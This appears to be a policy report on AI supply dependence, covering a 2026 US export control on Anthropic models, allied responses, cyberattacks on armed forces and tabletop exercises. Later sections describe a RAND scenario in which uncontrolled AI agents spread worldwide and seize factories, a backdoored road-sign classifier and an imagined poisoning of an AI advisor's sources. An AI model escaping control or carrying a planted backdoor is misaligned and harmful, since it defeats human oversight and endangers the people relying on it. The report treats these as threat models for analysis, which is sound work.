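Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two ways the letter extended export law. The Commerce Department appears never to have treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology before. It had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, and companies had relied on those opinions when they sold online services abroad.

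The department eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, it exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored that model to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejected harmless programming requests more often.

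Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published on 2 July, reports that the administration was still withholding the most powerful models from allies.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the single demonstration attack in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in getting its products back on sale, but it named the models it tested, including three made by competitors, so others could check the result.

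European politicians called the order a "kill switch". Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it wasn't deliberately aimed at Europe or any other ally. This is probably true of the first two weeks, when American customers also lost the models. The exemptions of 26 June fit Farrell and Newman's theory better, because a group of American organisations regained Mythos 5 while most foreign ones had to wait. Whatever the motive, other governments learned that an administrative letter could cut off access to a model within hours.

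### Who lost access and what it cost them

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Companies that used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access, because the order applied to the model's developer and not to the cloud service. Buying the model from two cloud companies therefore did not protect a company from the cutoff.

The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, wrote that British researchers had been studying Fable 5, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes his post and claims that the order shut down government and private projects worldwide. His post suggests a milder effect, since people still testing a product don't yet depend on it, and Fable 5 had been available to the public for only three days.

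Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had built the models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. The most specific complaint came from Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, claiming that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court examined how much harm it had suffered.

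The restrictions may also have weakened security. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses. Any foreign institution that hoped to move to Mythos 5 had to wait. In the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, leading figures call the restrictions an "own goal" that weakened the allies' shared cyber defences. Such a delay does not stop any work at the time, and it causes harm only if an attacker finds a flaw that the defenders would otherwise have repaired.

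### How allied governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be making a mistake if they didn't diversify. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. French politicians as far apart as the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right Jordan Bardella called for more national control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

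Governments also tried to regain access to American models. At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron and other leaders discussed using the most advanced ones through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Meanwhile, France announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier and cited the Anthropic case as a reason.

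On 3 June, before the withdrawal, the European Commission had proposed a programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) puts the programme's target at €422 billion of investment over ten years, but the Commission had not decided how to finance it. Only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

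The order may also have hurt American companies. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the order undermined the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. If foreign customers switch to Chinese models in response, future American cutoffs will affect them less.

### The US military's dispute with Anthropic

A military can also depend on a supplier in its own country. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first frontier model on the department's classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

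After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, but gave the military six months to phase them out. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in strikes on Iran the following day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on the government.

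Anthropic sued on 9 March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. Under these provisional rulings, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but was excluded from Defense Department contracts. By the end of June, Anthropic was saying that it worked closely with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies.

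The case shows that a supplier's terms can rule out uses that military commanders want, and that removing the supplier takes time. Politicians set the six-month deadline, so it does not show how long a replacement would take. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order, so a substitute was available, although staff would still have had to test it and connect it to existing systems. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused a military operation to fail.

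A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs US national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep control of the systems their missions rely on. Without a comprehensive federal law, the government can regulate the suppliers themselves only through "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls and supply-chain designations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

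### Starlink and the International Criminal Court

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the June withdrawal as another step towards making such cut-offs normal. Earlier disputes involved satellite internet and office software, with stronger evidence of military effects for satellite internet.

Much of Ukraine's army has used SpaceX's Starlink satellites to communicate since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In September 2022, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for a sea drone attack on Russian ships. According to an early account, he had switched off an existing connection, but his biographer later corrected this. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered staff to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

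The clearest evidence of dependence on foreign technology comes from an accident. On 24 July 2025, a software failure took SpaceX's Starlink network offline around the world for about two and a half hours, and the head of Ukraine's drone forces said that it went down along the entire front. Even so short an outage could deprive drone crews of the video they needed to find a target. In February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government blocked unregistered Starlink terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. SpaceX's decisions could therefore weaken either army.

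The International Criminal Court in The Hague is a less certain case. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is unclear from these accounts who decided to disconnect him. In October, the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

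### Where the computing power is

The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nolan cites. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from those two countries.

Britain is rich and has good researchers, yet its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of electricity, compared with 130 to 180 megawatts for a typical cluster used to train frontier models. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet.

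*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's independence by dividing the AI computing power it controls by the total it uses. It proposes a similar measure for frontier models, because owning computers doesn't help much if a foreign company can withdraw the models that run on them.

American AI companies also depend on foreign suppliers. They need advanced chips from Taiwan, whose manufacturers need machines from the Dutch company ASML. This gives some smaller countries bargaining power, but most have no comparable product to withhold.

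### What protection would cost

Countries may spend heavily to protect themselves against a cutoff that never happens. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own satellite navigation systems. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost in the tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its system despite its long alliance with the United States.

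Training a competitive model domestically would give a country the most independence, but a cluster of 100,000 AI chips alone costs $3 billion to $5 billion and soon becomes outdated. Many national programmes also still depend on American companies. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since 2024, but it relies on American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China.

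Running an existing open-weight model on domestic computers is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a system able to serve a government and its critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model, so a ministry would need to have the computers ready before an emergency.

CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* claims that no country can suddenly ban an open model. This is true of copies that users have already downloaded and can run themselves. But developers can keep their next model private, and governments can forbid companies to host or use a foreign one. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies to publicly defend open models. A country also has to check a foreign open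 model for hidden flaws before relying on it.

Using several suppliers helps only if they are independent. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners at the US government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports this limit. A foreign customer that had contracts with both companies could not have used the newest models from either.

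Governments could instead negotiate guarantees, such as published reasons for any restriction, advance notice and exemptions for allies. These would cost little and could prevent another withdrawal without warning. However, the supplier's government is most likely to break them when it believes its own security is at stake.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
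| Domestic frontier model | Withdrawal of foreign models | Billions of dollars, with repeated upgrades | Imported chips; too expensive for most countries |
| Open-weight model on domestic computers | Withdrawal of an online service | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Weaker than the best closed models; future versions may stay private |
| Access guarantees | Sudden or unexplained restrictions | Political conditions | The other government may break its promise |
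| Several suppliers | Failure or restriction of one company | Extra contracts and testing | Little help if they all answer to the same government |

Most countries would probably get the best value by keeping an open-weight model that can keep essential services running and using foreign frontier models for other work. The backup can be less capable than the model it replaces, as long as staff have practised using it.

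### What deeper dependence would change

The June withdrawal is a weak test of how much damage a cut-off could do, because it lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models remained available. Customers could also use older OpenAI models or Chinese ones, which reportedly did most of what Fable 5 could do, according to the German Marshall Fund.

The two invented cases below show how the same 18 days could cost much more. Both assume a country that produces $10 billion a day and makes up none of the lost work later.

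| | Light use, good substitutes | Heavy use, no ready substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output that relies on the model | 5% | 30% |
| Share of that work lost | 5% | 50% |
| Output lost in 18 days | $450 million | $27 billion |
| Share of annual output | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The loss is 60 times larger in the second case, with a factor of six due to wider use and a factor of ten due to the lack of a substitute. A country could therefore use AI widely and still limit the damage if its businesses kept a working alternative.

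Keeping an alternative to an AI model available may become harder as AI takes on more important work. A programmer can try a different model in an afternoon, but a hospital has to check that a replacement is safe for patients. An AI agent that handles a company's orders may depend on hundreds of connections set up for one particular model. Staff may also have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

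Deeper dependence would also make a cut-off more costly for the supplier's country. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong reason to oppose restrictions. In June, a security concern outweighed that commercial interest within days of the models' release. Woodward and Rogoyski consider whether the case was an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They point to the US government's new process for reviewing frontier models before release, which makes future restrictions easier to impose.

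Armed forces have less time to find a substitute. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said after the withdrawal that the most capable models were already being used in drones, defences against drones and cyber security.

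## What non-kinetic attacks have done to armed forces

An armed force needs communications, navigation, supplies, working weapons, factories that can replace its losses, and commanders with accurate information. Hackers and jammers have interfered with most of these in real conflicts. The effects usually lasted hours or days, and many coincided with physical attacks. Nobody has shown that AI caused any of the losses described here.

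### Communications and the Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They got into the network's management system through a badly configured remote-access device, then sent commands that overwrote essential data in customers' modems. Tens of thousands stopped working across Europe. In Germany, a manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating power. The satellite was unharmed, but Viasat had to ship almost 30,000 replacement modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

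Ukraine's armed forces used the network, but it is unclear how much the attack harmed them. In March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, called it "a really huge loss in communications". He later explained that the army relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite link as a backup. Both statements can be true, since losing a backup does little harm while the main system works. Ukrainian forces held Kyiv despite the attack, but Ukraine hasn't published which units lost contact or for how long, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack changed any battle.

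A later attack did more damage to civilians. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the intruders had been inside the network since at least May. It also said the attack had little effect on the army because the army didn't depend on mobile operators. The service had reason to play down the damage, but its explanation is plausible because armies expect an enemy to attack their communications and prepare alternatives.

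### Navigation

Jammers drown out satellite navigation signals with radio noise, and similar equipment can send false signals. Both attacks are non-kinetic because they corrupt the data a weapon uses without damaging the weapon.

The clearest case is Russia's jamming of Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell that the United States supplied to Ukraine. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by the Washington Post in 2024, jamming reduced the share of shells that hit their targets to less than 10 per cent, and Ukraine stopped using them. A gun crew needs an average of two shells per target if half of them hit, but ten if only 10 per cent do, so jamming can deplete an expensive stockpile without a physical attack on it.

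This effect lasted for months, much longer than most cyberattacks on armies, because a jammer keeps transmitting, and replacing a modem or restoring a backup can't bring the signal back. But jammers have to operate fairly near the front, and their transmissions reveal where they are, so the enemy can bomb them.

### Ports, railways and power

Armies rely on civilian companies to move people and equipment. In 2014, a US Senate committee published an investigation of the contractors that would transport American forces in a crisis. It found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into these companies' systems at least 20 times in about a year, and that the military's transport command knew of only two of the break-ins. That is a serious gap in reporting, but reading a shipping company's files does not in itself disrupt its shipping.

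Ukraine's state railway carries soldiers and weapons as well as passengers. In March 2025, a cyberattack shut down its online ticket sales for several days. Passengers had to queue at stations, but the trains kept running.

Spying on supply routes is more dangerous when the spying country can also hit them with missiles. In May 2025, American and allied agencies reported that Russian military intelligence had hacked companies delivering aid to Ukraine. It had also targeted cameras near border crossings and railway stations, probably to track shipments.

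In October 2022, hackers from Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, opened circuit breakers at a substation in Ukraine as Russia began a series of missile strikes on the country's cities. Small Wars Journal presents the timing as deliberate. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, said only that the two attacks coincided and that the hackers may have waited for the right moment. The missiles did much more damage to the grid, so it is hard to say what the hackers added.

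### Volt Typhoon

US officials are most worried about intruders who haven't disrupted anything yet. In May 2023, Microsoft and several governments revealed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into infrastructure companies in the United States, including on Guam. Guam is a Pacific island with American bases that would be important in a war over Taiwan.

In February 2024, American agencies said the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They were highly confident that it had done this so that China could disrupt operational technology during a crisis or war.

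Part of the evidence is public. The industrial security company Dragos found that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small power and water utility in Massachusetts and taken information about operating procedures and the grid's layout. This information would be very useful to a saboteur but has little value for ordinary espionage. That makes the officials' explanation convincing, but it doesn't show that the group could have cut the power, or that a power cut would have delayed American forces. China denies responsibility.

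Hackers can also maintain long-term access only to spy. MeriTalk describes a different Chinese campaign, exposed in 2025, in which hackers altered routers to stay inside telecommunications, transport and military networks while they copied data. The same access could later let them shut systems down, so investigators have to infer the hackers' purpose from what they take and which machines they choose.

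### The advisory on Integrity Technology Group

The advisory of 8 October 2026 on Integrity Technology Group, a cybersecurity company in Beijing, has the same difficulty. Ten agencies from seven countries signed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI seizes Integrity Tech tools amid Flax Typhoon advisory*. The agencies say the company builds hacking tools and breaks into networks for hackers linked to the Chinese government, including the group Flax Typhoon.

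On the same day, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized seven internet domains used to run two of the company's tools. Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026) lists what the tools did:

- Between April and December 2022, Microscan looked for weaknesses at a power company in South Carolina, airports in Japan and Poland, and gas and power companies in Taiwan.
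- Microscan also scanned two Taiwanese universities, and the hackers broke into both soon afterwards.
- FishHub, still in use in March 2026, broke into networks through targeted phishing and then stole files or gave the company's clients remote access. About 20 Taiwanese universities are confirmed victims.

The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains* points out that the court filings don't establish that anyone broke into the power companies or airports. The confirmed harm is data theft, mostly from universities.

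The warning about sabotage came from CISA official Chris Butera, who said, according to ExecutiveGov, that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing". He was describing Chinese hackers in general. The advisory itself, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China’s Integrity Technology Group*, describes an effort to steal sensitive data around the world.

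None of these accounts reports that the hackers used AI. The hackers have used Microscan, a collection of more than 1,300 ready-made test scripts, since at least 2017. Ordinary automation like this could already search widely for targets, so an AI tool that only scanned more networks would add little.

Exposing Integrity Technology Group has had limited results so far. The FBI took down the company's network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices in September 2024, but some of its other tools remained accessible. The company rejected the allegations when the US Treasury sanctioned it in January 2025, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the latest allegations as politically motivated.

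### What testers did to American weapons

The best evidence on weapons comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviews tests that the Defense Department ran from 2012 to 2017 on weapons under development. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in that period had cybersecurity weaknesses that could have stopped a weapon from doing its job. Weapons rely on software for functions such as aiming missiles, flying aircraft and supplying pilots with oxygen.

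| What the defences should do | What happened in some of the tests |
|---|---|
| Keep intruders out | Two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and fully controlled it within a day |
| Protect passwords | One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds; others looked up default passwords online |
| Detect an attack | One team worked unnoticed for several weeks; another made no attempt to hide and still went undetected |
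| Respond | Operators tried to block a team, which easily got round them |
| Recover | Operators needed outside help to restore a system |

Some of the failures were human. One team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. Another system's intrusion alarm was always red, so its users had learned to ignore it.

Several programme officials thought the tests were unrealistic, because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The testing organisations replied that a real enemy could spend months or years on a single target, while most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests probably missed many weaknesses, but they also gave testers information and access that an enemy would need espionage to get.

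GAO also warned that each example applied to a single weapon and that the manufacturer might have fixed the problem before soldiers received the weapon. At least one system kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access. The tests measured whether testers could take control, not how many missions a force would lose or whether it could switch to another weapon.

### What has been fixed

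Repairs were slow. By the time of one test, the programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials had a solution but hadn't applied it, and they blamed a contractor's error.

The Defense Department issued at least 15 new policies and guides between 2014 and 2018, and for the first time explicitly applied its cybersecurity rules to weapons. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found more testing and better access to experts, but three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the department signed them.

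GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that fewer major programmes than in the previous year completed the recommended cybersecurity assessments before important decisions. Among programmes designed to deliver weapons quickly, four of 19 (21 per cent) had completed the assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 (25 per cent) a year earlier. That difference is too small to show a decline, but both figures are low. Some programmes tested later than recommended, when weaknesses are harder to fix. Most also had no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device, even those already inside.

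The annual assessment records whether programmes did the tests but gives no overall count of weapons that testers could still take over, so it is unclear whether a two-person team would now need more than a day to take one over.

Staff cuts may make this harder to find out. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* reports that a reorganisation reduced the workforce of the Pentagon's independent testing office. The remaining staff took on more programmes, often in unfamiliar areas, and the office had gaps in its electronic warfare expertise. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* quotes GAO's conclusion that weapons were now more likely to reach soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not identify any weapon that had done so.

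### Arms production

Attackers have halted work at arms suppliers, though usually for money. In June 2019, ransomware shut down Asco, a Belgian manufacturer of aircraft parts whose customers include the makers of the F-35 fighter. The company closed factories in four countries and sent about 1,000 employees home. Losing one supplier delays fighter production only if the assembly line runs out of that supplier's parts before the factory reopens.

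Sabotage might be harder to notice than a shutdown. In Global Security Review's *Quiet Warfare* (2026), Greg Sharpe argues that intruders in America's defence industry study production schedules and suppliers to find points where a small delay would spread. He says AI helps them search engineering files and messages much faster. He expects the damage to be slower work, higher costs and doubts about whether the United States can arm itself, but he documents no case of a weapon delayed this way.

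Such an attack would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary delay. According to GAO's 2026 assessment, major American weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, and many keep postponing their milestones. A saboteur who added two months to one of them might never be discovered, but would achieve very little. The threat is more serious for ammunition and spare parts during a war, when an army may use up in weeks what its factories make in a year.

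### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas. President Trump said the city's lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the US military's Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the aircraft.

Neither man explained how the power failed. Later press reports, citing unnamed officials, attributed the blackout to a cyberattack. American aircraft were also bombing targets in and around the city that night, so the public evidence doesn't establish how much of the blackout, if any, a cyberattack caused. If the reports are right, the cyberattack gave the helicopters a few hours of darkness and confusion, and the raid needed no more than that.

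When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Caine again said that cyber and space forces had been among the first to act and had disrupted Iran's ability to see and communicate. The Pentagon has not published which systems failed or for how long. Air strikes soon destroyed many of the radars and command posts that such an attack would have targeted, which makes the claim hard to check.

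Hackers linked to Iran attacked civilian targets by exploiting internet-connected programmable logic controllers, small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. US agencies described the attacks in an advisory issued on 7 April, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In July, the agencies added advice on detecting malicious changes to reusable pieces of the controllers' code. Such changes are a more direct threat than data theft because they can alter what a machine does. An attack on a town's pumps would have military consequences only if a base or a port depended on them.

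### Corrupted information

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of false information hiding an attack. The worm recorded normal readings from Iran's centrifuge plant and replayed them to the operators while it drove the machines at damaging speeds. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges over several months, which Iran later replaced.

No public case shows an enemy corrupting an AI system that advises a commander. In Small Wars Journal's *The AI Battlespace* (2026), Captain Scott Pleasants imagines one in which communications fail during a military crisis and a specialist asks an AI system for help. The answer sounds expert but contains a flaw that an enemy planted in the AI system's sources. The specialist follows it, and hours later the whole communications system collapses.

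This would require the enemy to know which sources the AI system reads and to plant the flaw before the specialist asked. The specialist would also have to apply the advice without testing it and be unable to undo the change. Automation bias makes specialists more likely to skip testing, especially under pressure. The other conditions depend on espionage and on how well the army manages its networks.

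### What AI might change

In the table, "shown" means AI has done this to real targets, "tested" means researchers have demonstrated it in an experiment, and "supposed" means the claim is based on reasoning.

| How AI might help an attacker | Against civilian systems | Against armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Find software flaws faster than owners can repair them | Tested | Supposed |
| Break into many suppliers at once | Shown | Supposed |
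| Fool cameras and other sensors that use AI | Tested | Supposed |
| Mislead an AI system that gives advice or takes actions | Tested | Supposed |
| Adapt jamming to new navigation receivers | – | Supposed |

Faster discovery of flaws would be a particular problem for weapons because their software takes so long to fix. Officials from one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months. Testing matters because a faulty update to an aircraft's controls could kill the crew. Some weapons also have to return to a particular base to be updated.

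An attacker would still need a way to reach a weapon's software. Most weapons have no direct internet connection, although radio and radar receivers can provide less obvious routes. An AI model would also need a copy of the software, or something close to it, to search for flaws. The manufacturer already has the software and could run the same search first, so much of the risk depends on how quickly weapons programmes can test and install fixes.

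Attacking more targets at once could disrupt logistics much more, because a force with several ports can use another if one closes. Suppose an army can choose from three ports, and an enemy has a 30 per cent chance of closing each one on the day the army needs a port. If the attacks are independent, the chance of closing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If AI doubled the chance at each port to 60 per cent, the chance of closing all three would be about 22 per cent, eight times as high. The attackers who used ARTEX in 2026 tried to break into thousands of companies, but they were stealing data and didn't need their attacks to succeed on the same day.

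In a 2017 experiment, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a model to recognise road signs correctly, except that it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. An army could try something similar to hide its tanks from an enemy's drones. It would have to tamper with the enemy's model or guess how it worked, and the trick would have to work despite mud, distance and bad light. Cheap decoys and camouflage nets fool people as well as machines, so AI may just be another sensor for armies to deceive.

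AI can also reduce the effects of an attack. Some Ukrainian drones, for example, use image recognition to stay on a target after jamming has cut the link to their pilot.

### Why most effects are short

Military planners often need only a short disruption, as in the Caracas raid. The Viasat attack would likewise have been most useful during the first hours of the invasion of Ukraine.

Attackers also tend to lose their access when they use it. After a blackout or network failure, defenders know that someone is inside and can disconnect the system, replace equipment or go back to manual control. An intruder with only one chance has good reason to save it for the start of a war. This would explain why Volt Typhoon stayed quiet for years, although a group that was only spying would have stayed quiet too.

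The record also misses more of the slow, hidden attacks than the sudden, visible ones. A blackout during a bombing raid makes the news, but if someone quietly makes an army's spare parts less reliable, the army may blame its suppliers, and nobody will count the loss as an attack.

Secrecy could bias the record in either direction. Armies hide their losses so that the enemy doesn't know what worked, which makes attacks look less effective than they were. Governments that boast of a success rarely give details outsiders could check, which can exaggerate the effect of an attack. Even GAO, which had access to the test reports, left out the weapons' names and kept some descriptions vague.

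Some of the missing evidence may not exist even in classified form. According to GAO, before its recent reforms the Defense Department had no process for examining how a cyberattack on one system could affect an entire mission. By 2018 the department was trying to include such attacks in large military exercises to learn which missions would fail and what alternatives commanders would have.

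## Exercises, official warnings and forecasts

Nobody has documented an AI attack that caused a national loss, so governments and investors have to rely partly on expert judgement from exercises, official warnings and forecasts. How much weight a judgement deserves depends on who made it, what they knew, what they stood to gain and whether anyone can check it later. Most forecasts of AI attacks are too vague to check. One precise forecast has reached its deadline, and the attack it described didn't happen.

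### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025, RAND began running an exercise about a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, each about two hours long, in which players took the roles of the US president's senior national security advisers.

The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Someone has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power companies across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computers around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows why.

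The players' advice depended mostly on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, with China in it if possible |
| AI agents | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. A wrong guess about the source of the attack could therefore do more damage than the attack itself, by starting a war or wasting time needed to contain the agents.

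The players also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might control. They considered deliberately shutting down vulnerable equipment, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could switch off only those. They also wanted estimates of what a shutdown would cost the economy. Colonial Pipeline faced a similar choice on a smaller scale in 2021, when it shut down its own pipeline as a precaution.

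The exercise is useful for finding such gaps in planning, but it can't show how likely the attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario. Smith and colleagues chose a loss of control over AI because the harm could be very large, and they acknowledge that how this would happen is unclear. They also told players to assume that the weaknesses of 2025 would remain, which ruled out better defences. Many players concluded that the country could not respond effectively, but that conclusion follows partly from a scenario in which the agents have already spread everywhere.

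The results also depend on who played. Across the four runs, 33 of the 50 places went to analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and 17 to current or former government staff and leaders. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. In the fourth, all 11 had government experience, so that run is a better guide to how a real meeting might go. RAND invited many of the players because they already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so they may have taken the scenario more seriously than other officials would.

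Philanthropic donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, helped pay for the research. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, but they could still affect which dangers researchers have the money to study.

Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine such scenarios in about a year. Repeating a scenario shows how different people react to the same crisis, but no number of runs can show how often that crisis will occur.

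### Exercises with officials and members of Congress

An attacker may need much less destruction to achieve a military aim than to do lasting economic damage. The Sociable quotes *Inverted Rook*, a June 2024 RAND report in which an enemy attacks infrastructure to frighten Americans and keep their leaders busy while it acts abroad. The report called the United States "unprepared" to protect its infrastructure. In that scenario, a few days of confusion in Washington could be enough.

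European governments have tried similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing an invented crisis involving AI. The designers based the crisis on the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on AI risks. The designers included staff from AISI, which ran the cyber range tests, so the exercises aren't fully independent support for AISI's concerns.

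In *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, members of two congressional committees played against an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario begins in summer 2027, when Chinese forces effectively quarantine Taiwan and US intelligence detects preparations for a cyberattack. The agent may have been less predictable than a person reading from a script. But it could learn only from operations that somebody had discovered, and these may not resemble the ones China would save for a war.

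### What officials have warned about

The FBI and CISA alerts about ARTEX described attacks already under way. Other official warnings concern future risks. The most prominent is the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors threats to the global financial system. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, warned that frontier AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and that this could undermine confidence across financial markets, especially because so many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

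News reports may have overstated the letter. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, both put AI-driven cyber risk above every other danger to finance. In the Financial Stability Board's press release, the words "most immediate concern" come in a paragraph about frontier AI, so they could mean only that cyber risk is the most urgent danger from frontier AI. The release also warns of a disorderly fall in markets, fragile government debt markets and heavy borrowing to buy shares. It doesn't clearly rank AI above these, and it gives no probability for any of them.

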